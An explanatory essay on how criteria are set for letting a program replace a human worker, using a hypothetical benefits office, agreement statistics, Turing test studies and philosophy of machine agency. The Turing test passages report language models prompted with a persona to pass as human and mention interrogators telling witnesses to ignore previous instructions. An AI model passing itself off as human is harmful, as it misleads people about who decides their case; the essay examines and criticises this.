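# When a computational artifact is good enough to replace a human agent: how the criteria are set

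## What a replacement criterion has to specify

A replacement criterion is an explicit rule for when a program performs well enough to replace a human in a given task. Organisations need one whenever somebody proposes to give a program work that people now do, such as reading X-rays, marking essays or deciding who gets a loan. Philosophers of computing have argued since the 1970s about which decisions machines may make at all, and statisticians have methods for telling whether one performer is as good as another. A replacement criterion draws on both, because somebody has to set a level of performance and defend it to the people the decisions affect. People commonly shorten the criterion to a requirement that the machine do the job "just like" a human, often with a percentage attached.

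### A rule with a number in it

In a hypothetical benefits office, examiners decide 1,000 applications a month, granting or refusing each one. A vendor offers a program, and the manager says it may take over once it decides "just like" the examiners on 95% of cases. Two people who accept this rule could run honest trials of the same program and reach opposite verdicts, even though the 95% figure makes the rule sound precise.

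One reason is that the manager has not said which cases the criterion applies to. Suppose an ordinary month brings 900 simple applications and 100 hard ones, and the program matches the examiners on 99% of the simple ones and 60% of the hard ones. It then matches on 951 out of 1,000 and passes. If a local factory closes and the next month brings 700 simple applications and 300 hard ones, the same program matches on 873 and fails.

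She also hasn't said which examiners the program must match. If one examiner would grant an application and another would refuse it, no program can match both, so someone has to decide whether it must agree with the examiner who handled the file or with, say, the majority of the office.

A replacement criterion also has to specify whether two decisions match when they differ in amount or in the reason given. For example, an examiner and a program might both grant a claim, but the examiner awards 450 a month and the program 400. Or both might refuse a claim, the examiner because the applicant earns too much and the program because a signature is missing, which the applicant can fix.

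The 95% agreement requirement allows the program and the examiner to differ on 50 applications a month, or 600 a year. Whether the office can accept that depends a good deal on whether the result is 600 payments that start a week late or 600 families without an income. The manager has given no reason for choosing 95% over 90% or 99%.

Finally, a program can pass a trial by luck. A program whose true rate of agreement is only 90% will still match the examiners on 95 or more out of 100 randomly drawn applications about once in seventeen trials. It will almost never match them on 950 or more out of 1,000. So the manager must also specify how large the trial will be and what chance of a lucky pass she will accept.

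### Artifact, agent, replacement

A computational artifact is a program, or a machine run by one, that people made to do a task. An object that happens to carry out arithmetic is not yet a calculator, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out. To judge whether a device works, people need a specification, which is a description of what the device ought to do. The current version of the entry adds the philosopher Raymond Turner's distinction between models and specifications. Engineers revise a model that doesn't match the system it describes, but they revise the system when it doesn't match its specification.

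If a manager adopts the rule "just like the examiners", the examiners' conduct becomes the specification. Every disagreement then counts against the program, even when the examiner was wrong.

The human agent is the person the program would replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out the ordinary philosophical usage, in which the agent is the person or group that performs an action and the patient is whoever or whatever the action affects. Here, the agent is the examiner and the patient is the applicant. Performance is what an observer could record of what the examiner or the program does in the task. That includes the decisions and, if the criterion counts them, things like speed and the reasons given.

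In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) argued that performance in this sense is, in principle, enough to judge a computer's competence. People infer that other people are competent from their record and the justifications they offer, mostly without examining their inner workings, and Moor saw no reason to treat computers differently. He did grant that inspecting the program is often useful in practice, since a program that generally performs well can still have hidden bugs.

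Replacement means that the artifact does the task and no human redoes it or decides in its place. If a human still decides, the artifact is assisting. Moor made much the same distinction between computers as tools for calculation or consultation and computers as full decision makers. He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people could make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to. The benefits program might have the ability years before anyone authorizes it to decide.

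The same score can mean quite different things for a program that advises and one that makes the decision. One of Moor's examples is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. That may be useful in an adviser, since a physician can ignore advice they dislike. If MYCIN had prescribed the drugs itself, no physician would have been able to reject the other 25% before they reached the patient.

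A program can replace an examiner, rather than assist her, even if people still work in the office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes countries where computer systems already do much of the work of issuing decisions on social benefits, student loans and tax returns, and where the staff whom citizens meet have little chance to question or change the result. Responsibility has moved to the managers and computer experts who turn the rules into code. An examiner who signs 1,000 decisions a month without reading them is not deciding, so by the definition above the office has already replaced her. The program also still counts as a replacement if a tribunal hears appeals against its decisions as it did against the examiner's, because hearing appeals was never the examiner's task.

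In a mixed arrangement, the program might decide the 900 simple applications and pass the 100 hard ones to examiners. The program then replaces examiners in a narrower task, and the criterion must also cover how reliably it tells simple applications from hard ones.

Keeping a human in charge is not always the cautious choice. Moor imagined a world where computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and accidents rise sharply whenever people override them. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral case for not letting people override the computers. That case depends entirely on the accident figures, so someone would have to collect them before relying on it.

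### Good enough

A performer is "good enough" if it meets a threshold, and how far it exceeds the threshold makes no difference. "Best available" is a ranking, so it depends on the other candidates. "Perfect" means making no errors.

Suppose a panel of senior staff judges which decisions are right, and the office requires a replacement to get at least 91% of them right. The examiners score 93%, one program scores 92% and a more expensive program scores 96%. The 92% program is good enough, though the examiners and the other program both score higher. If the office had required 97%, the more expensive program would still be the best available, but it would not be good enough.

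Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. He argued that some work, such as certain factory jobs and prolonged space travel, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it can be morally better to accept some loss of competence and spare people from doing it. This argument is weaker in the benefits office, because the examiners would get the relief and the applicants would bear the errors. It still shows that a program can be good enough while being less competent than the people it replaces, provided someone can say what is gained and who bears the loss.

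Perfection is a poor standard for a different reason. Replacement depends on how the machine compares with the humans, who make mistakes too. No computer can get every decision right, since no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But as Moor observed, that limit seems to hold for people as well.

### The parts of a criterion

To turn the manager's sentence into something that two people could apply with the same result, she has to fill in seven things.

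- Task and case mix: what the artifact is to decide, on which range of cases the office compares it with humans, and how often each kind of case occurs.
- Comparator: the human performance against which the office measures it, such as that of the average examiner, a careful examiner or a panel of experts.
- Measure: the quantity that the trial yields. The agreement rate, the share of cases on which the artifact gives the same output as the human, is one candidate. The share of decisions that a panel judges right is another.
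- Threshold: the value that the measure must reach for the artifact to pass.
- Margin: the largest shortfall against the comparator that the office is willing to accept.
- Strength of evidence: how many cases the trial needs, and how small the chance must be that an inadequate program passes.
- Further conditions: whatever must hold besides the score, for instance that every refusal letter states a reason, or that the office can switch the program off and have examiners back at work within a week.

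A threshold and a margin are interchangeable only if the office knows how accurate its examiners are. If it knew they were right 93% of the time and would accept a program two points worse, the threshold would be 91%, and either number would determine the other. But the office knows the examiners' accuracy only from a sample. If they are really right 96% of the time, a fixed threshold of 91% lets through a program five points worse than they are, whereas a two-point margin would require 94%.

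A criterion might allow the program to decide first applications for housing support if three conditions hold. First, on all such applications from March and September, the share of the program's decisions that a three-person panel judges right is less than two percentage points below the examiners' share. Second, a program that falls short by two points or more would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing the trial. Third, every refusal letter states a reason. The manager's staff could dispute any part of this criterion, which is an advantage over "just like".

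Filling in these parts takes value judgements, such as how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful grant. Moor wanted people to keep making such judgements. He thought computers might one day decide many things, but should never decide what our basic goals and values should be. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this separation is impossible because values are intertwined with computer decision making. The benefits office example supports her, at least in small matters. If a program refuses every application with a late document, each of those refusals puts punctuality above need, even if nobody in the office chose that ranking. Moor's rule can still be used to settle who signs off the criterion, but it can't keep values out of the program.

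### Thinking, moral standing and doing the job

Someone who dislikes the program may say that a machine cannot really think, or that it is not the kind of thing that may judge a person. Such objections tend to confuse three questions: whether a machine thinks, whether it is a moral agent or deserves moral concern, and whether it may do this job.

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it with another. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher holds that rough behavioural equivalence (sameness under a stated set of observations) to a being whose moral status people already accept is sufficient ground for believing that a machine has moral status, but is not what that status consists in. Knowing whether a machine thinks or has moral status does not tell a manager whether to replace a worker with it. A dog deserves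 moral concern but cannot decide a benefits claim, and cash machines took over counting out banknotes from bank tellers without anyone having to settle whether the machines think.

Some writers tie the job to moral agency, at least for jobs that involve judging people. In *Computers and Morality*, Thompson (1999) imagines a "mechanical magistrate", free of prejudice and indigestion and with a perfect memory for statutes. He argues that people submit to judgement on the unspoken assumption that the judge takes responsibility for it, so the magistrate would have to be a moral agent. He sees no obvious way for an artifact to become one, since we bring children into the moral community knowing that we were once like them, and we were never like artifacts. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a related objection and states explicitly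 that the problem is not that computers will make morally worse decisions.

If that is right, certain tasks should have no replacement criterion, and no trial result could answer the objection, even if the threshold were raised from 95% to 99.9%. Moor accepted part of the premise, that computers are not legally or morally responsible and cannot be sued, but he concluded that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the machine is, how anyone has shown it, and why using it here is better than using a human. His view seems to me more workable for an office where a named manager answers for the program's decisions, though it fails if nobody actually answers for them.

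Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, offer a way to discuss a machine's job without first settling whether the machine could be a person. They compare computers with people who act for a client, such as stockbrokers and lawyers. A broker pursues the client's interests within the limits of a role that has its own morality. They still speak of the moral agency of computers, but mean a kind that does not depend on consciousness.

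A client can sue a broker whose conduct falls below a certain standard of diligence or authority. Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop such standards for computers too, perhaps before putting them into operation. In the benefits office, a replacement criterion based on these standards would specify which applications the program may decide (authority) and how well it must decide them (diligence).

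The comparison is imperfect, and Johnson and Powers point out one difference. Human agents often have a duty to gather and update the information they need, while whether a computer has adequate information depends on the program and the person it serves. An examiner who notices a missing payslip can telephone the applicant. If the program cannot, a trial on complete files will overstate how well it would do the examiner's job. It is also hard to say who the client is. People choose their brokers and can dismiss them, but the applicant chose neither the examiner nor the program, and both act for the state.

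The remaining consideration is the applicant's own view. In *On Computable Morality*, Whitby (2011) notes that machines already give moral advice and even make moral decisions, and that it is unclear how people will react once they notice. He proposes replacing the tangle of questions about machine morality with the plainer question of under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement made by a machine. He argues that such circumstances exist, which makes the practical problems urgent, but he does not conclude that the development is good. A speaker at a workshop on military robots, quoted by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, asked whether you would let another person make a moral decision on your behalf, and then whether you would let a machine do so.

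People may resist a program even if it performs well. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* describes experiments in which people read about a surgery or a missile strike that either a human or a machine had decided on. They found the machine's decision less permissible even when the surgery or strike succeeded. The cases were hypothetical, and people may feel differently about a benefits claim, but the result means that a program could match the examiners on every recorded decision and still meet resistance. The content of the judgement matters too. Myers and Everett report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust advisers who reason in a utilitarian way, by adding up the welfare at stake, and expect machine advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones.

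Moor worried about the opposite error, that people accept a computer's output too uncritically. An office that measured only acceptance could install a bad program that everyone trusts. If the manager cares whether applicants accept the program's decisions, she can make acceptance a further condition, with its own evidence, without changing the measure of performance.

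## What "just like a human" can mean

In the benefits office, "just like the examiners" could mean at least five different things. Here h(x) is the examiners' decision on an application x, and p(x) is the program's.

- Same decisions: p(x) = h(x) for every application x. The agreement rate measures how close a program comes to this.
- Same proportions: each possible decision makes up the same share of the program's decisions as of the examiners', whichever applications those decisions fall on.
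- Indistinguishable: a judge who may ask certain questions for a certain time identifies the program no more often than by guessing.
- Equal quality: some measure of how good the decisions are, such as the share that a panel judges right, comes out the same for both.
- Same procedure: the program reaches its decisions by the same steps as the examiners.

A program can satisfy one of these and fail the others badly. Suppose the examiners refuse 50 of a month's 1,000 applications, and a program ignores the files and refuses 50 applicants at random. Its refusal rate is exactly the examiners' 5%. On average, the examiners will also have refused 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 of the applicants it refuses. The program therefore grants 47.5 applications that they refused and refuses 47.5 that they granted, which makes 95 disagreements and an expected agreement rate of 90.5%. This raw rate is high even though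 the program finds, on average, only one in twenty of the applicants the examiners refused. Statisticians have corrections for agreement that arises by chance.

A program that matches the examiners in quality can also make very different decisions. Suppose a panel of senior staff concludes that the office should have refused 120 of the 1,000 applications. The examiners refused 50 of those and wrongly granted the other 70, so they were right 93% of the time. A program that refuses all 120, along with 70 people who qualify, is also right 93% of the time. But it refuses 190 people a month instead of 50, and it disagrees with the examiners on 140 applications. The examiners' errors cost the state money, while the program's errors leave 70 families without the income they qualify for.

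Whether a judge can distinguish the random program from the examiners depends on what the judge sees. If the program copies the examiners' standard letters, a judge who reads a month's letters without the files has no way to tell them apart. If she also had the files and an afternoon to read them, she would soon find refusals that no rule explains. A judge who sees response times could identify even a program that made exactly the examiners' decisions, because it might reply within two seconds at three in the morning.

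Using the same procedure as a person doesn't guarantee the same decisions, because people are inconsistent. Suppose an examiner refuses a certain kind of borderline application 30% of the time, depending on how tired she is or which page she reads first. A perfect copy of her, working independently, would match her on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of such applications. The copy would fail a test that required 95% agreement on them, and the examiner would probably fail it too if she decided the same applications again a year later.

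### Sameness relative to observations

The five senses have a common form. Two performers are equivalent relative to a set of observations if every observation in the set gives the same result for both, or the same within some tolerance if the observation is a measured rate. Adding an observation can separate performers who were equivalent before, but it can never make different performers equivalent. For example, the random program is equivalent to the examiners relative to the monthly count of refusals, but not if the office also looks at the names of the refused applicants.

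The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives an example from chess in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. An observer who can see which column each piece stands on, but not which row, cannot tell a bishop's move from a rook's move sideways, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the rows can follow the game no better, but combining the two records recovers the whole game.

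Floridi also insists on stating what values an observation can take. An examiner can grant an application, refuse it or write back to ask for a missing payslip. A trial that records only grants and refusals won't show that the program never writes back. Some differences show up only over many cases, as in Floridi's example of a coin that must be tossed repeatedly to find out whether it is fair. One odd refusal could be anybody's mistake, but comparing a few hundred letters with the files would show that the random program doesn't use the files.

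The definition is useless if no observations count, because then everything is equivalent to everything else. It is also useless if every possible observation counts, because then nothing is equivalent to anything but itself, and even an examiner on Tuesday isn't equivalent to the same examiner on Monday. "Just like a human" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody says which observations count.

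### Turing's test as a criterion

Turing's 1950 test has most of the parts of a replacement criterion, though it is best known as a proposal about thinking. Turing started with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. As Floridi points out, "as often" implies many games and a statistical comparison. The comparator is a man pretending to be a woman, and the threshold is how often the interrogator decides wrongly when he plays.

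Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People have also treated this forecast as a pass mark, under which a machine passes if it fools the interrogator in three games out of ten. In the version most common now, a machine competes directly with a person and both try to seem human. The natural standard there is five in ten, because an interrogator who can't tell them apart will be right half the time.

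The number also depends on how many witnesses the interrogator talks to. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time. The best version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Real people passed in only 66%, so parity with humans in this design meant a 66% pass rate, and GPT-4 fell short of it.

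Two years later the same researchers returned to Turing's arrangement in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was human. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,023 games. They tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with ELIZA and the older model GPT-4o as baselines.

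GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. The plain instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona instructions also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much about the world. The researchers chose this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator chose the program over the person.

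| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that both models pass when they have the persona. For LLaMa, this conclusion rests on not finding a difference. The undergraduates chose it in 45% of 108 games, so few games that the true rate could be as low as 36%. The researchers recognised this problem and used ELIZA as a check. Interrogators chose ELIZA significantly less than half the time, so they could evidently spot a weak imitation. They were therefore unlikely to have all been guessing, but they could still have missed a smaller difference.

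The GPT-4.5 result is statistically firmer. Interrogators chose the program as the human in 73% of the games, so reversing all their verdicts would identify it correctly 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona was detectably different from the real people because it was more convincing. It would therefore fail a criterion that literally required indistinguishability, but it would satisfy an office that only wanted the program to be at least as convincing as a person.

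With plain instructions, the verdict depends on the threshold. Across both groups, interrogators correctly identified the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. Those figures are within Turing's 70% limit but well short of parity. The verdict also depends on the judges, since both models did much worse against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because students could ask fellow students about the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. They leave open whether experts, longer conversations or rewards for correct answers would change the results.

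Whether such a test can justify replacing a person depends partly on what the interrogators asked. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or used known tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. A persona that claims to know very little is well suited to this test but would be unfit for work that requires knowledge, such as examining benefits claims.

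Jones and Bergen say the test measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They suggest that such programs could take over parts of jobs that consist of short conversations. Their study supports the claim that the other party wouldn't notice, at least in typical exchanges of eight messages over about four minutes. It provides little evidence that the programs could do the jobs, because the witnesses only had to seem human. An applicant who writes to the office to ask about a deadline needs the correct date, so a program that gives the wrong one can't replace a person there, even if it seems human.

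### Choosing the level of abstraction

The verdict depends on the observations, so it matters who chooses them and why. Floridi calls a finite, non-empty set of observations a level of abstraction, and he expects people to choose one for a purpose. Someone tasting a wine attends to its colour, acidity and fruit. A buyer looks at the maker, vintage and price, while a cellar manager needs to know the serving temperature and how many bottles are left. On this account, critics who say that Turing's test should include creativity are objecting to his choice of level.

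*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) applied the idea to moral agency. An entity is an agent at a given level if, at that level, it responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without being prompted (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

Their example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in about 1960 to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the move. After the game, he adds beads for moves that led to a win or a draw and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. The learning isn't visible in a single game, but someone who watches a long series sees Menace improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone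 who can also see the beads sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing them, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on the observations. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. A spam filter, for instance, is morally bad if it misfiles more email than people have agreed to tolerate. Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability, which requires only that the agent was the source of the harm, from responsibility, which requires the right mental states. One practical attraction of this distinction is that if a program was wrongly refusing people, the benefits office could suspend it without first finding out whom to blame.

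Critics feared that nobody would take the second step. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, had argued that computers lack the intentions to act that moral agency requires, though she counted them as moral entities of another kind. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, objected to how the question was framed. They argued that people decide whether to think of a program as a moral agent, rather than discovering that it is one, and that they do so while the technology's meaning is still unsettled and different groups have different interests in the outcome. Johnson and Miller wanted computer systems to be understood in connection with the people who make and use them, and they thought that talk of artificial moral agents would draw attention away from those people.

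Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used Floridi and Sanders's own method to make a related point. They distinguished the user's level from the designer's level and imagined an agent that works from a table of instructions. If the program cannot modify its table, someone looking at the designer's level can see a difference between it and a human being. They concluded that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argued that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the program can rewrite its table completely and learns well enough to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

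Floridi and Sanders held that levels can be compared and assessed, so stating one openly allows for several views of a system without making them all equally good. This is a fair defence against the charge of relativism, but it does less to address Johnson and Miller's worry about who has the power to set the level.

In the benefits office, the vendor will naturally propose a level that contains only applications and decisions. This level is reasonable for checking whether applicants get the decisions they should. At that level the program may be equivalent to an examiner, even though someone at the vendor wrote its rule about late documents and could change it overnight for every applicant. To determine who answers for a wrongful refusal, the office must also consider the vendor's staff and the official who approved the program.

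### Same outputs, different insides

At the designer's level we can also see how the program works, so we can ask whether it has to work the way a human does. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a program and a person weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

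To multiply 17 by 6, you can add six 17s, or work out 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 and add the results. Both methods give 102, so they are weakly equivalent. An observer could still tell them apart by timing them. Repeated addition takes far longer for 17 × 60 than for 17 × 6, while the other method hardly slows down. Pylyshyn proposed using timing evidence, along with the intermediate steps that people report, to test whether a program really models human thought.

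He needed strong equivalence because he wanted to explain how people think. An office that wants applications decided doesn't need to explain that, and strong equivalence could even be a drawback, since a faithful model of an examiner would reproduce the mistakes she makes when tired along with her reasoning.

Weak equivalence is closer to what the office wants, but it is hard to establish because it covers every possible input and a trial covers perhaps 1,000. Suppose the examiners refuse anyone with savings above a limit, while the program has learned to refuse anyone from three streets. During the trial, every applicant over the limit happens to live on those streets, and no other applicant does, so the program and the examiners agree on every application. A year later a hostel opens on one of the streets, and the program refuses its residents, whatever their savings. Moor granted that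 inspecting a program is useful for finding hidden bugs of this kind. Inspection can give the office grounds for predicting how the program will handle new applications, even if its steps are quite unlike an examiner's.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour, and store them all in a machine. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types out the next line. It would pass Turing's test until its stored conversations ran out. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence, and that any intelligence on display would belong to the programmers. If he is right, whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

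Nobody could build this machine for a long test. If an interrogator could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a conversation of four turns would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion, stored paths. A conversation of a hundred turns would need 10³⁰⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. The numbers still matter when setting a criterion, because they show that a longer test rules out ways of passing that a short one allows.

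A lookup table can be an acceptable replacement for a human agent. Printed tax tables replaced much clerical arithmetic, and people accepted them even though the tables had no understanding of tax. If an application consists of ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible applications, and a committee could write and check the right decision for each. Such a table might well decide applications better than any human examiner, and the committee would plainly be answerable for every entry, much as Grodzinsky and colleagues held designers to be. With forty questions there are about 1.1 trillion possible applications, and no committee could check them. The table also can't handle applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form, and somebody has to rewrite it whenever the law changes. So the office can ignore Block's conclusion about intelligence, but it has to ask which cases the table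 covers and who will keep it up to date.

### Machines that pass as human

Of the five senses, indistinguishability is the only one that rewards a program for misleading people about what it is. The moral Turing test, which limits the conversation to questions of right and wrong, also rewards this. Turing's interrogators know that a witness may be a machine, but an applicant who writes to the benefits office may not know that a machine could be answering.

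In *Behind the Mask*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2015) examined various robots that can masquerade as human in a range of settings. They found that the ambiguity these robots create raises numerous concerns, and they urged careful thought before anyone develops them. Jones and Bergen raise a similar concern about their own results. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money, which lowers the value of real currency. If people can't tell which conversations are with other people, they may come to value all their conversations less.

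In the benefits office, an applicant who wrongly believes she is writing to a human examiner may describe her circumstances at length, hoping that a person will use discretion. She may also not ask for a human to review her case, because she thinks one already has. Neither harm would show up in the agreement rate or in a panel's verdict on the decisions.

The office can prevent both by stating on every letter that a program made the decision. The program would then fail any test of indistinguishability, though its decisions would not change. The experiments with surgery and missile strikes suggest that some applicants may trust a decision less if they know a program made it.

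## Matching a human on a fraction of cases

The manager's 95% threshold applies to the agreement rate, which is probably popular because anyone can compute it from two columns of decisions. But a program that does the examiners' work well and a program that never opens a file can both reach 95%. To interpret the figure, the office needs to know how much agreement chance would produce, how often the examiners agree with each other, and what the consequences of a disagreement are. If the program handles long tasks or replaces several examiners at once, there can be serious problems even when the agreement rate is very high.

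### Agreement by chance

If the examiners again refuse 50 of a month's 1,000 applications, a program that grants every application matches their decisions on the other 950 and satisfies the manager's rule.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept their own rate of granting but paid no attention to the files:

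κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the chance that both grant plus the chance that both refuse. For the program that grants everything, that is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

A better program might refuse 50 applications, 25 of which the examiners also refused. It disagrees with them on 50 applications, so its agreement rate is again 95%. Its expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and its kappa is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. If the examiners and the program each refused half of all applications, 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

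Raw agreement and kappa can diverge just as sharply in real data. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. On the 568 of these that human reviewers had written, the two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time about whether the criticism was correct. Kappa was only 0.12, while another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81. None of these figures measures agreement between humans and AI.

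Kappa was low because the scientists thought most of the criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Observed agreement was 84.7%, and a kappa of 0.12 implies that chance alone would produce about 82.6%. Two judges would reach that level if each called about 90% of the criticisms correct and chose which ones at random.

AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With two possible answers, expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases given one of the answers, averaged across raters. Here it is about 17.4%, so AC1 is (0.847 − 0.174)/(1 − 0.174), or 0.81. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, AC1's expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5, however unevenly the answers are split.

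Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa is known to drop when one answer is rare. Kappa was unstable in their own data. Raw agreement was 87.6% on criticisms written by AI reviewers, only three points higher than on those written by humans, but kappa was 0.47, nearly four times as high. They also describe an AC1 of 0.81 as "almost perfect", a label that the statisticians Landis and Koch devised for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the labels don't suit AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

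AC1 has a more serious drawback for an office deciding whether to replace people. The table compares three programs with examiners who refuse 50 of 1,000 applications.

| Program | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 | Examiners' refusals it also refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants everything | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0 of 50 |
| Refuses 50 at random | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 | 2.5 of 50 on average |
| Refuses 50, half of them correctly matched | 95% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 25 of 50 |

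AC1 gives a slightly higher score to the program that grants everything than to the one that finds half of the examiners' refusals. That may not matter in the peer-review study, since nobody suspected the scientists of judging without reading. But a trial of a vendor's program has to rule out that the program decides without reading the cases, and kappa is much better for this. Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, however, and it counts wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equally. The office would learn more from two figures: the share of the examiners' refusals that the program also refuses, and the share of their grants that it also grants. A program that grants everything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

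### The human ceiling

Chance sets a floor for the agreement rate. The rate also has an upper limit, because examiners disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. Researchers often call the rate at which humans agree with each other the human ceiling, and judge a program by how close it comes.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to simulations of individual people. The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. They gave a language model what each person had said and asked it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again and matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. The original version of the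 study divided the simulations' accuracy by this kind of consistency figure. In the current version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best simulation that hadn't trained on other participants' answers was right 72.8% of the time, or 92% when divided by 79.5%.

That figure looks high partly because it doesn't account for the floor. Always giving the sample's most common answer, regardless of the person, is right 59.3% of the time, which scales to 75%. A simulation given only people's demographic details, such as age and race, was right 60.4% of the time, which scales to 76%. Measuring progress from the floor to the ceiling is more informative. The best simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between them, or 67%, while the demographic one covers 5%.

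The word "ceiling" is also a little misleading, because a program can match people more often than they match themselves. If an examiner refuses borderline applications 30% of the time, she matches herself on them only 58% of the time, but a program that always grants them matches her 70% of the time. A program that beats the human ceiling may therefore be more consistent than a person without making better decisions. In the survey study, if each answer were an independent draw from a person's usual range of answers, the best possible predictor would score between 79.5% and 89%.

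Two humans often agree on far fewer than 95% of cases. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues report that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers, the two would have agreed on 75% of them, with a kappa of 0.33. A rule that an AI reviewer must match a committee's verdict on 95% of papers would therefore require far more agreement than two human committees reached.

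Individual criticisms vary even more than verdicts. Another human made the same criticism as a given human reviewer in 25.8% of cases, and a single AI reviewer did so in 27.1%. By that measure the AI matches a human, but only because human reviewers agree with each other so little.

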